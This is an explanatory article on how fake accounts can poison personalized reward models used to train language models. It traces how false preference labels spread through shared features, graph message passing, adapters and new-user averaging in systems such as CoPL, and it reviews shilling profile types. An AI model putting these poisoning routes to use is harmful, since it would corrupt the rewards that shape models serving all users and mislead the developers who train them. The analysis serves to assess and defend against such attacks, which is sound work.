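# Poisoning attacks that spread between users of personalized reward models

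## What personalized reward models are and why they pool preferences

A personalized reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response by how much a particular user would like it. Developers use these models to adapt chatbots and other language models to people who want different things from the same prompt, such as a three-sentence answer or a full derivation. The models learn from preference labels, each of which records one user's statement that response a is better than response b. Labels are easy to collect because most people can pick the better of two answers even when they cannot explain the choice, but each user gives only a few. Most personalized reward models therefore pool preferences, which means they use some users' labels to help predict what others prefer. As a result, one person's feedback, honest or not, can change the scores that the model computes for someone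 else.

### From labels to scores

Ordinary reward models, which do not distinguish between users, are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models toward what people prefer. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages, in which developers first fit a reward model to preference labels and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A reward model can also be used after training, to score several candidate responses from the language model so that the system can return the highest-scoring one. In both uses, errors in the scores affect the answers users see.

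The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s. If $f(u,a)$ is the score of response a for user u, the probability that u prefers a to b is

$$P(a \succ b \mid u) = \frac{e^{f(u,a)}}{e^{f(u,a)} + e^{f(u,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(u,a) - f(u,b))}}$$

An ordinary reward model leaves out u and gives every user the same scores. If a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and the probability that the user picks a is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

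Training searches for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as minimizing $\log(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$ summed over all labels, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The slope of this function determines how strongly each label shifts the scores. With the scores above, a label in favor of a raises a's score relative to b's with a strength of 0.27, while a label in favor of b lowers it with a strength of 0.73. Labels that contradict the model's current prediction therefore have a stronger effect than labels that agree with it, whoever wrote them.

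### Why one model for everyone fails

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which 51% of users prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A system that knows who is asking could satisfy all of them. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores in a single model is $\ln(51/49)$, or about 0.04, which is nearly a tie even if no user is indifferent.

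*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a population consists of groups with different preferences, any single Bradley-Terry-Luce model has a minimum prediction error, which a larger network cannot reduce. This minimum rises as the groups' preferences move further apart. Tests in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this result. They used pairs of good responses in which one met a particular user's stated criteria and the other ignored them. Human annotators rated the responses that ignored the criteria above 4 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but below 1.5 for fit with the criteria. The best general reward model, working without the user's profile, picked the right response 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. Some of that accuracy probably reflects general quality, since the responses that met the criteria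 still scored slightly higher on it.

Personalized reward models have to treat disagreement between users as information, whereas standard training treats it as noise. They therefore lose a simple safeguard, because a label that goes against the majority is no longer suspicious for that reason alone.

### Why one model per user lacks data

A separate reward model for each user would have few labels to train on. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, put the usual number at 5 to 15 labeled pairs per user. Their source data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, held 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about two and a half each. They kept only users with at least five pairs and only questions on which tastes plausibly differ, which left 131 users with a median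 of seven pairs. From PRISM, a research dataset with participants from many countries, they kept 723 users with a median of 22 pairs.

A reward model typically turns each response into a list of several thousand numbers and scores the response with a weighted sum of them. If the list has 4,096 numbers, a separate model for one user would have to learn 4,096 weights from seven yes-or-no answers. It could fit those seven answers perfectly and still predict the eighth no better than chance.

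More labels from the same people would solve only part of the problem. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a model's measured error and its true error across the whole population. The bound falls to zero as the number of raters grows, even with one label apiece, but not if the number of raters stays fixed, however many labels each of them gives. For a fixed budget of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. The proof assumes that raters are a random sample of the intended users, which open registration does not guarantee. If a service keeps the bound small by collecting one or two labels from each of a great many accounts, a fake account with two labels looks like any other.

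### Five ways of pooling

Recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have long pooled preferences through a technique called collaborative filtering. If two people have agreed about the items both have rated, the system uses one person's other ratings to guess the other's. The ratings form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and almost all of it is empty. The method relies on the assumption that a few underlying tastes explain the whole table, and uses those tastes to fill the gaps. Personalized reward models apply the same assumption to responses, but there is no fixed list of responses, so the models must learn a function that can score any text.

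The most common design is **a shared representation with a personal weight vector**. A network shared by all users scores each response on a few features, $\phi(x,y)$ for prompt x and response y. Each user has a short list of weights $w_u$, and the reward is the weighted sum $w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$. If the features were conciseness and formality, a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 would care mostly about conciseness. Park and colleagues analyzed this structure in 2024; Bose and colleagues, Barreto and colleagues and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) turned it into working systems. For a new user, the system learns only the weights and keeps the features fixed. In experiments with artificial raters, Barreto and colleagues needed about 30 comparisons for this.

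The way a model is fitted determines how much influence each account has on the shared features. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues average the error within each user before summing across users, so an account with three labels counts as much as one with three hundred. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) counts every label equally, so a user's influence is proportional to the number of labels they submit. An attacker would want many accounts under LoRe's rule and many labels when every label counts equally.

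Eldagla and colleagues also split each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a multi-country preference dataset, deleting the deviations after training changed accuracy on unseen labels by less than 0.1 percentage points. On PRISM, the deviations brought no reliable benefit either. The method did recover personal tastes that the researchers planted in artificial data, but it may have missed weaker or differently encoded ones. If the common part accounts for nearly all of the model's predictions, anyone who changes it changes every user's scores.

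Kang (2026) proved in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that this kind of feature sharing reaches its best possible efficiency only if the users' weights, taken together, cover every feature direction that could change which response is best. It seems to follow that if few honest users care about a direction, the model has very little evidence about it, and fake users who concentrated there would face little honest data to counteract theirs.

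**Shared low-rank adapters** give each user more personal parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large network by adding a correction to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes P-ShareLoRA, in which user i's correction is $BW_i$. All users share B, which fixes the directions in which the network may change, while $W_i$ is personal and sets how far it moves along each. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and adapters of rank 8, B and each $W_i$ hold 32,768 numbers apiece. Learning B needs fewer labels from each user as more users join, but $W_i$ is still thousands of times larger than a vector of eight weights. The published test used the five most active labelers in a summarization dataset, with 5,373 comparisons each, far more than the seven a user might supply.

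**Mixtures of preference types** assume that the population has a limited number of typical tastes. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) places K prototypes in a space of responses. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and the user is expected to prefer whichever response is nearer to it. All users share the prototypes and the map into the space, but each user has their own mixing weights. Park and colleagues also studied a stricter version that sorts users into clusters and trains one reward model per cluster, so only cluster membership is personal. Shen and colleagues instead set the mixture from the prompt and its context, such as instructions or interaction history, so all users share both the reward functions and the router that weights them.

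With **learned user embeddings**, the model represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, which it uses as an input when scoring a response. The simplest version keeps a table with one embedding per user and adjusts the entries during training. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains an encoder, a network that reads a user's labeled pairs and computes the embedding from them. All users share the encoder and the scoring network, but each has their own embedding. Since the scoring network need not be a weighted sum, the same change in its parameters can raise a response's score for one user and lower it for another.

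**A preference graph** has users and responses as its nodes and links each user to the responses they judged, with a positive sign for preferred and a negative sign for rejected. A graph neural network learns an embedding for every node by message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates its embedding from those of its neighbors. After one step, a user's embedding reflects the responses that user judged. After two, it also reflects other people who judged the same responses, and further steps reach people who have no responses in common with the user. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for a personalized reward model. Users share the message-passing rules, the response embeddings and the scoring network, but each has their own starting embedding and links. Message passing combines these with information from neighbors, so even the nominally personal final embedding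 depends on other people's data.

Sparse labels also make the user-specific parts of the model fragile. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier weight-vector methods for estimating each user's weights as a single point with no measure of uncertainty. These estimates don't show whether a user's weights are based on five labels or five hundred.

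Reward models can be personalized with almost no pooling. In SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, a language model writes a short description of a user from that user's own labels, then uses the description to judge new responses. Users share only the underlying language model and the instructions for writing descriptions, which the researchers tuned on a separate set of users.

### Poisoning

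Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from to change what it learns. Here, an attacker corrupts the preference labels by submitting manipulated feedback through fake users, which are accounts the attacker creates or controls. Researchers who study recommender systems have long called this practice shilling.

Careless users also produce false labels, but with much milder effects. For example, suppose 100 pairs of responses have ten honest labels each, split seven to three in favor of response a. If people clicking at random add one label to each pair, the average tally becomes 7.5 to 3.5, and a still wins. If fake users instead put 100 labels on just ten of the pairs, with ten votes for b on each, those pairs end up at 7 to 13. Coordinated false labels can therefore reverse preferences on pairs the attacker chooses, while random errors only make preferences less clear. Labels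 from an honest user with rare tastes are true, so they fit neither case.

Poisoning also differs from manipulating a finished model. Someone who finds a phrase that a trained reward model overrates can exploit it without changing the model's parameters, and this affects only responses that contain the phrase. Poisoning corrupts the parameters, which affects everyone's requests until the operators retrain the model on cleaner data. In a weight-vector model with frozen features, a fake user who joins after training distorts only the fake account's own weights, but the account's labels can harm other users once the model is next retrained.

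Attackers may want a target response, such as praise for a product, to score higher. A less obvious aim is to mislead developers. Eldagla and colleagues warn that someone could poison a dataset so that it appears to contain individual preferences that do not exist, which would lead developers to build personalization that does not serve its users. These attacks depend on the shared parts of the model, because a false label that affected only the account that submitted it would harm nobody else.

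## Tracing how one user's feedback changes another user's reward

One can judge how exposed a system is to poisoning by listing the parts its users share and tracing how a user's label affects each one. CoPL, the personalized reward model that Choi and colleagues built on a preference graph, shares information between users in four places: the embeddings of responses, the weights of the graph network, the adapters in the language model that scores responses, and the average of similar users' embeddings that is used as a new user's embedding. Choi and colleagues did not test CoPL against attackers, so the attack routes described here are inferences from its architecture.

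### A thinly labeled graph

CoPL starts from a fixed set of response pairs, and each user judges a small random sample of them. Each label adds one positive and one negative edge to the graph. The main experiments used 10,000 simulated users and 25,993 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings of each response for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cared about one of these attributes and chose accordingly. In the two-group version, UF-P-2, half the users cared about helpfulness and half about honesty, and each gave 8 labels. In the four-group version, UF-P-4, 2,500 users cared about each attribute, and each gave 16. (These are the "ALL" settings. In the "AVG" settings, the number of labels varies between users around the same averages.)

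With 8 labels per user, the graph holds 80,000 labels for 25,993 pairs, or about 3.1 per pair. With 16, it holds about 6.2 per pair. The samples are random, so the counts vary. At an average of 3.1, about 5% of pairs should have no label and 14% should have exactly one. At that average, a typical pair has only about three honest labels to offset a false one, which is also very few for taking a median.

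However, random sampling makes it hard to attack a particular pair. A fake user who receives 8 random pairs has an 8 in 25,993 chance of seeing the target pair. To expect three labels on it, an attacker would need about 9,700 accounts, nearly as many as there are honest users. If a service lets users skip pairs, three accounts are enough, because each can keep skipping until the target pair appears.

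### How false labels spread through response embeddings

In each round of message passing, a user u receives messages from the responses that u judged. For positive edges, the message is

$$m_u^+ = \sum_{r \in N_u^+} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u^+|\,|N_r^+|}} \left( W_1 e_r + W_2 (e_r \odot e_u) \right)$$

Here $N_u^+$ is the set of responses that u preferred, $N_r^+$ is the set of users who preferred response r, and $e_r$ and $e_u$ are the current embeddings. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Negative edges use the same formula with their own two learned matrices. The network adds the messages from positive and negative edges to a transformed copy of the user's current embedding, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. It updates response embeddings from users in the same way. CoPL performs these updates four times, using 512-dimensional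 embeddings.

If a fake user prefers response a, part of that user's embedding enters a's embedding in the next round and reaches every honest user who judged a in the round after that. CoPL runs four rounds, which carry it further. Choi and colleagues present this long reach as an advantage. In their example, one user judges pairs (a, b) and (c, d), another judges (c, d) and (e, f), and a third judges (e, f) and (g, h). The first and third users share no pair, but message passing can still align their embeddings if their tastes agree. If one of these two users were fake, they could affect the honest one in the same way.

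Negative edges matter as much as positive ones. On UF-P-2, the graph network correctly predicted 84.84% of users' labels on pairs it had not seen them judge, but only 72.94% without negative edges. A monitoring system that checks only for suspicious endorsements would miss false rejections, which spread just as far through the graph.

The fraction in front of each message normalizes it by degree, the number of edges a node has. This keeps popular responses and busy users from outweighing the rest. It also means that a fake user who connects to a response both adds a message and scales down the honest ones.

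### A toy calculation

A simplified version of the network shows how much of an honest user's message a few fake users could supply. It keeps only the positive edges, lets $W_1$ pass embeddings through unchanged, and drops the $W_2$ term, the nonlinear function and the copy of the user's own embedding. Every user has 8 positive edges and every response has 3 honest neighbors, which corresponds to pairs that have the average number of labels and on which everyone agrees. Messages travel for two rounds, from users to responses and back to users.

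Before the attack, each edge has weight $1/\sqrt{8 \times 3}$. A message from one user to another crosses two edges, so its weight is 1/24. The honest user receives three such messages through each of 8 responses, for a total weight of $8 \times 3 \times 1/24 = 1$. (One of the three is the user's own embedding coming back.)

Now suppose three fake users, who also have 8 positive edges each, connect to one of the 8 responses. That response then has 6 neighbors, and the weight of each message through it falls to $1/(8 \times 6) = 1/48$. The fake users supply $3/48 = 1/16$, or about 6%, of the whole two-round message. The response's honest neighbors also supply 1/16, down from 1/8, and the other seven responses still supply 7/8. If every honest embedding were 1 and every fake one were −1, the honest user's message would fall from 1 to 0.875.

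For any two users u and v, the same arithmetic gives v a weight in u's message of

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_v|}} \sum_{r \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_r|}$$

where the sum runs over the responses they both preferred. *LightGCN* (2020), which introduced a simplified graph network for recommender systems, reads its own coefficient of this kind as a sensible measure of similarity. One user's influence on another grows with the number of items they share, and it is larger when those items are less popular and when the other user is less active. Among honest people these are good signs of similar taste, but a fake user can arrange all of them.

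| What the three fake users do | Their share of the honest user's two-round message |
|---|---|
| Give 8 positive edges each, one of them to a shared response with 97 honest neighbors | 0.4% |
| Give 8 positive edges each, one of them to a shared response with 3 honest neighbors | 6% |
| Give a single positive edge each, to that same response | 16% |
| Give 8 positive edges each, copying all 8 of the honest user's choices | 50% |

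Accounts with one label each are more effective here than accounts with eight, because the normalization divides by the square root of the sender's degree. Copying one person's choices is more effective still (last row), though the attacker has to know those choices.

The toy network is close to one that works. When Choi and colleagues removed the nonlinear function and the transformation matrices but kept the negative edges, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell only from 84.84% to 80.61%. But the percentages in the table are shares of weight, and a fake user's share of the damage may be very different. A fake user whose embedding matches those of the honest neighbors changes nothing, however large its share of the weight. Including the user's own embedding, which the toy network leaves out, would dilute the fake users' influence, while two more rounds would give them more paths to the user. Measurements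 of such attacks on graph-based recommender systems are a better guide to the size of the effect than this arithmetic.

### How training spreads labels through shared weights

After the last round, the network scores a response for a user by the inner product of their two embeddings, $s_{u,r} = e_u \cdot e_r$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{u} \sum_{(a \succ b) \in D_u} -\log \sigma(s_{u,a} - s_{u,b}) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

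where $D_u$ is the set of labels from user u and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry-Luce loss, and the second discourages large parameters. The parameters $\theta$ include all the matrices used in message passing, as well as the starting embeddings of all users and responses.

Every user's embedding passes through the same matrices, so when training adjusts them to fit a false label, the change affects even honest users with no connection to the fake user in the graph. One label among 80,000 can't change the matrices much. The danger comes from many fake users repeating the same pattern, because the matrices store regularities that hold across users.

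Training on a fake user's label also adjusts the starting embeddings of nearby honest users. Message passing mixes those embeddings together, so the score that the network computes for the fake user depends on them, and training changes them to fit the label. In CoPL, other users' labels can change any user's parameters, except perhaps those of a user who is isolated in the graph.

The loss counts every label equally, so it favors accounts with many labels, whereas message passing favors accounts with few. Capping the number of labels per account would limit an attacker's influence on the loss but would not remove the advantage that accounts with few labels have in the graph.

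### Adapters shared by everyone and adapters shared by similar users

The graph network can score only responses that are already in the graph. To score new text, CoPL trains a second model, a language model with LoRA adapters, in which the correction to a weight matrix for user u is

$$\Delta W_u = A_s B_s + \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i A_i B_i$$

All users share the adapter $A_s B_s$. The other eight adapters are called experts. A small network called a gate takes the user's embedding from the graph, computes a score for each expert and keeps only the one with the highest score. That expert gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the other seven get zero. The language model uses the user's embedding only in the gate.

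Every label trains the shared adapter, so a false label slightly affects all users' scores. An attacker could concentrate the effect by targeting one expert, since Choi and colleagues found that the gate tends to send users with the same preferences to the same expert. Suppose each group of 2,500 users in UF-P-4 had its own expert. If 130 fake users gave labels similar enough to one group's to reach its expert, they would supply about 5% of that expert's training labels while making up only 1.3% of all users. To reach that expert, they would have to label most pairs honestly and give false labels only for the target response.

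Poisoning could also change which expert an honest user gets. The gate keeps only the top expert, so a small shift in the user's embedding often has little effect, but it can switch the user to a different expert if two are nearly tied. The 6% in the toy calculation might therefore have a large effect on a few honest users and almost none on the rest, and average accuracy would barely change. The effect is most likely to show on pairs that groups disagree about. On UF-P-2, CoPL's accuracy on such pairs was 56.89%, while the single model for all users scored 49.86%, which is about chance.

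Some experts were inactive in the experiments because the training did nothing to spread users evenly. With fewer active experts, more users share each one. Replacing the experts with a single adapter would not reduce this sharing, because every label would then train an adapter that everyone uses. Choi and colleagues tried such a version, with a larger adapter that received the user embedding as an extra input, and its accuracy on UF-P-4 was 62.28%, compared with 62.57% for the version with experts.

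### New users and the average of their neighbors

Someone who joins after training has no embedding yet. CoPL builds one from the newcomer's first few labels without any further training. It finds existing users who preferred at least one of the same responses and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the newcomer's labels. The match between an existing user u and the newcomer $u^*$ is

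$$\gamma_{u,u^*} = \sum_{(a \succ b) \in D_{u^*}} \log \sigma(s_{u,a} - s_{u,b})$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that u would have made all the newcomer's choices. The weight of u in the average is proportional to $e^{\gamma_{u,u^*}/\kappa}$, where the temperature $\kappa$ controls how strongly the average favors the best matches.

Choi and colleagues illustrate this with three existing users and a newcomer who has given two labels. The model's probabilities that the existing users would make the same two choices are 0.8 and 0.7 for the first user, 0.7 and 0.7 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.7 for the third. At a temperature of 1, the users' weights are proportional to the products 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07, which gives 50%, 44% and 6%. The experiments used a temperature of 0.07, which raises each product to a power of about 14 and changes the weights to 87%, 13% and practically zero.

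If an attacker added a fake user with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, that user would get 42% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at 0.07. At the lower temperature, the average nearly copies the single best match, so a fake user who fits a common taste slightly better than real users do could determine almost all of a new user's embedding.

Two things limit the harm. First, the copied embedding affects rewards only through the gate. If the fake user has the same expert as honest users with similar tastes, the newcomer still gets roughly the right rewards, unless that expert is itself poisoned. Second, the fake user must share a preferred response with the newcomer. If both judge 8 random pairs, the chance that they have at least one pair in common is about 0.25%. A hundred fake users covering 800 different pairs would overlap with about 22% of newcomers. A service that shows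 every newcomer the same opening questions would lose this second protection, because every fake user who had answered them would overlap with every newcomer.

In experiments on UF-P-4, with 100 new users and 50 test pairs each, the weighted average reached 61.62% accuracy and a plain average of the same neighbors reached 59.91%. Fitting an embedding to only the newcomer's own labels, which would close this route, reached 59.24%, about 2.4 percentage points below the weighted average. Including users four steps away in the graph instead of two made no significant difference, so an operator who keeps the average has little reason to widen it.

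### How much of CoPL's accuracy comes from the graph

On UF-P-4 with Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, CoPL's accuracy on new pairs was 62.57%. It fell to 56.75% when Choi and colleagues replaced the embeddings from the graph with ordinary learned ones. A single reward model for all users reached 56.15%, so removing the graph eliminated about nine-tenths of CoPL's advantage over a model with no personalization. The differences were smaller on UF-P-2, with 63.81% for CoPL, 62.09% without the graph, and 61.82% for the single model. An operator who removed the graph to prevent poisoning would therefore lose most of the accuracy gained from personalization.

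These accuracies look low partly because the language model is small. Even separate reward models for each group, trained on all the pairs with known group membership, reached only 61.52% on UF-P-4. The graph network reached 90.01% on pairs already in the graph. A false preference might therefore spread accurately through the graph but have only a small effect on the rewards for new text, so testing only one of the two models could be misleading.

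The closest thing to a measurement of influence between users comes from experiments that varied the sizes of the groups while keeping the total at 10,000. When users who cared about helpfulness went from one of four equal groups to a tenth of all users, accuracy for them fell from 71.56% to 64.20%. For users who cared about truthfulness, the same change in size, in a different mix, lowered accuracy from 57.17% to 52.55%. All the users were honest, so the makeup of the pool can lower a group's accuracy by five to seven points without any attack. The shrinking groups also lost labels from their own members, however, so the drops can't all be due to other users' influence.

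In a different dataset, made up of summaries, one group of simulated users preferred short summaries and the other preferred long ones. CoPL's accuracy remained high for both groups even when one made up only 10% of users, and the groups' embeddings formed separate clusters. This gives some reason for optimism, because fake users who all followed one simple rule might likewise end up in their own cluster, with their own expert, where they would do less harm to others. To affect an honest group, they would have to give feedback similar to that group's.

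### Other systems that pool through graphs

Graphs have spread to several neighboring kinds of personalization, and the routes differ from CoPL's in ways that matter to an attacker.

In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train AI agents with a personalized preference reward that comes partly from LightGCN, run on a graph of users and items. The reward feeds into reinforcement learning, so a distorted score could change the agent that serves all users. The model separates a user's real interests from a tendency to follow the crowd, and is meant to learn the interests mainly from less popular items. That would give fake users more influence on rarely chosen items. However, the popularity weight in the published formula is an added constant that would not affect training, so the actual behavior depends on the code. Removing this reward model lowered the overall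 score on a benchmark for personal assistants only from 0.771 to 0.760, which suggests that an operator could do without it with little loss in performance.

*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shares feedback between users through its training loss. The system learns directly from preference labels, without a separate reward model. Each user's label also trains the system as if that user's nearest neighbors in the graph had given it. These copies have a combined weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the user's own. A fake user could therefore get its labels treated as an honest user's by becoming similar enough to have that person as a nearest neighbor. Similarity depends on how many attributes, such as colors or textures, two users are both linked to. As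 defined, it counts an attribute even if one user likes it and the other rejects it.

*PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) personalizes without scoring responses by preference. It uses a graph of users, tasks, queries and language models to choose which model should answer each user. Users connect to nodes for types of task, so any two users who ask for the same type are two steps apart. The experiments had only four types, so a fake user could reach almost everyone, but only weakly, because each node averages over its neighbors and the largest test had 1,000 simulated users. New users enter the graph with a few interactions and no retraining. If the operator then recomputes everyone's embeddings on the enlarged graph, a fake account could influence others right away.

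*CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links users directly to one another by their similarity in particular respects, such as tone or values. It fills gaps in one user's profile with summaries and short quotations from similar users, which go into the language model's prompt. An attacker's own words could therefore end up in the prompt for an honest user's response. The system gives less weight to poorly supported profiles, but its reliability label measures how much evidence there is for a trait, so a fake user with a long, consistent history would score well.

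### Drawing the map for another system

The same exercise works for any system that learns from many users:

1. Choose one honest user and write down everything that goes into that person's reward, including embeddings, network weights, routing decisions and any retrieved text.
2. Mark each item that other people's data can change. Check the code as well as the paper, since a term that looks important in a formula may have no effect.
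3. For each marked item, identify the action that would let a fake user change it, and find out whether users can choose what they label.
4. Work out how much weight one account gets and what increases it, such as giving more labels, giving fewer, choosing rare responses or imitating a particular person.
5. Note when a change takes effect. It may be immediate, or it may wait for the next graph update or the next training run.
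6. Change one account's labels, rerun the system with the same random seed, and compare other users' rewards. Repeat this with one shared part frozen at a time to see which of them carried the change.

LoRe, the weight-vector model from Bose and colleagues, has far fewer paths than CoPL by which one user's feedback can change another user's reward. The main path is through the shared reward features, since LoRe does not average over neighbors or pass messages through a graph.

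## Describing the attacker: fake profiles, knowledge and control

An attacker's ability to exploit the paths between users depends on what the attacker wants, knows and controls. A threat model is a written list of assumptions about these things. The assumptions matter because a defense that works against one attacker can fail against another. For example, requiring a phone number for each account slows down someone who creates accounts with a script, but it doesn't stop a thousand real fans from agreeing to vote the same way. Most of the vocabulary for describing attackers comes from recommender systems, where researchers have studied fake users for more than twenty years.

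### What a threat model has to specify

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) wrote that an attacker may want to get an item recommended more often, get it recommended less often, or damage the whole system so that users stop trusting it. An attacker can also target one group of users, and Lam and Riedl expected such attacks to be easier to plan and harder to detect.

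Most experiments test only promotion because, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), an attacker can demote an item by promoting others. But reversing a promotion attack doesn't always demote an item. In one of Lam and Riedl's tests, the system recommended some films more often after fake users gave them the lowest rating. Combining promotion and demotion is also awkward. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) considered an author who wants to promote her own book and demote its rivals among fans of the genre. Fake users who rate the rivals badly no longer resemble the fans, who like some of those books.

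The second choice in describing an attacker is how much it knows. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by the attacker's access in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, gradients or training objective. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and typically builds an imitation of the model to practice on. A black-box attacker sees only what the service shows its users. *Spattack* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks for assuming access to all or much of the interaction history, which real services rarely expose. Results from such attacks are best read as worst-case estimates.

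The number of accounts and the number of labels per account need separate entries because a service can limit each separately. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, distinguish the effort of gathering knowledge from the effort of creating the profiles and ratings. A few short profiles take less effort to create and are less conspicuous than many long ones.

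The last part of the threat model is whether the attacker can choose what to rate. Recommender researchers usually assume that the attacker can, since anyone can look up a film and rate it. A service that learns from preference labels may not let users choose what they label.

### The parts of a fake profile

A shilling profile is the set of ratings that one fake user submits. It has up to four parts:

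- The **target item** is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, and it gets an extreme rating.
- **Selected items** are ones the attacker picks deliberately, usually to make the fake user resemble certain people. Some attacks leave them out.
- **Filler items** make the profile look ordinary and give it something in common with other users.
- **Unrated items** are all the rest.

The table shows a made-up film service with four honest users and one fake profile of each classic type. Ana likes horror and has not seen the target film.

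| User | Hit | Horror 1 | Horror 2 | Comedy 1 | Comedy 2 | Target | Correlation with Ana | Ana's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | – | 2.2 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.84 | – |
| Cara | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | −0.44 | – |
| Dan | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −0.62 | – |
| *Random* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −0.37 | 2.2 |
| *Average* | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.47 | 3.1 |
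| *Bandwagon* | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| *Segment* | | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 3.7 |
| *Love/hate* | 5 | 5 | | 5 | | 1 | 0.39 | 1.7 |

The last column comes from a user-based recommender, which predicts Ana's rating from people whose ratings correlate positively with hers. It calculates how far each person's rating of the target is above or below that person's average, then adds the weighted average of these differences to Ana's average. Before any attack, only Ben contributes to the prediction. He rated the target 1.2 points below his average, so the prediction for Ana is 3.4 − 1.2 = 2.2. Each fake row shows the prediction after that profile alone joins the four honest users. One fake user in five is far more than a real attacker could expect, so the table shows how the attacks work but not how much damage they would do.

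### Five hand-designed attacks

In a **random attack**, the fake user rates filler items at random around the average of all ratings on the service, so the attacker needs to know only that average, and only roughly. Whether the profile matches a given person depends on chance. The profile in the table correlates at 0.38 with Cara's ratings and negatively with Ana's, so it has no effect on Ana's prediction. However, about half of all random profiles would correlate positively with her ratings.

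In an **average attack**, the attacker sets each filler rating near that item's average, which many sites publish. This works because people partly agree about which films are good. In the table, the average-attack profile correlates at 0.47 with Ana and 0.45 with Cara, although their tastes are nearly opposite.

Lam and Riedl tested both attacks on ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film. On a user-based system, 100 random profiles raised the predicted ratings of 22 target films by 0.83 stars on average, and 100 average profiles raised them by 1.30. Even 25 average profiles, about 0.3% of all users, raised them by 1.03. With 100 average profiles, the number of target films in a typical user's top 40 rose from about 0.6 to 11.5.

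The system's average prediction error rose by only 0.019 stars in that last attack, so an operator who watched overall accuracy could easily have missed it. Obscure films gained the most places in the top 40. This is worrying because new films start out obscure and are the ones sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl searched MovieLens for signs that someone was shilling new films and found none. They admitted that their fake users would be easy to spot, since hardly anyone rates 3,404 films.

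The same attacks were much weaker against an item-based recommender, which compares films instead of people. It finds films with rating patterns similar to the target film's and predicts Ana's rating from her own ratings of those films. 100 average profiles raised its predictions by 0.47 stars, and 100 random ones raised them by 0.07. Lam and Riedl therefore recommended item-based systems, but this advice soon proved unreliable.

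A **bandwagon attack** gives top ratings to a few very popular items and random ratings to the fillers. The attacker needs to know only which items are popular, which anyone can learn from bestseller lists. Most users have rated these items, so the fake profile shares some rated items with almost every user. Mobasher and colleagues found the bandwagon attack nearly as effective as the average attack, which requires much more knowledge, but both had little effect on an item-based system.

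A **segment attack** gives top ratings to items that one group likes and, in its most effective form, the lowest rating to the fillers. The attacker needs a short list of the group's favorites. In the table, the segment profile is closer to Ana's ratings than Ben's ratings are, and its correlation with Cara's ratings is −0.87. The attack also works on item-based systems, because it gives the target and the group's favorites similar rating patterns. Adding two copies of the profile to the table raises an item-based prediction for Ana from 1.4 to 4.6.

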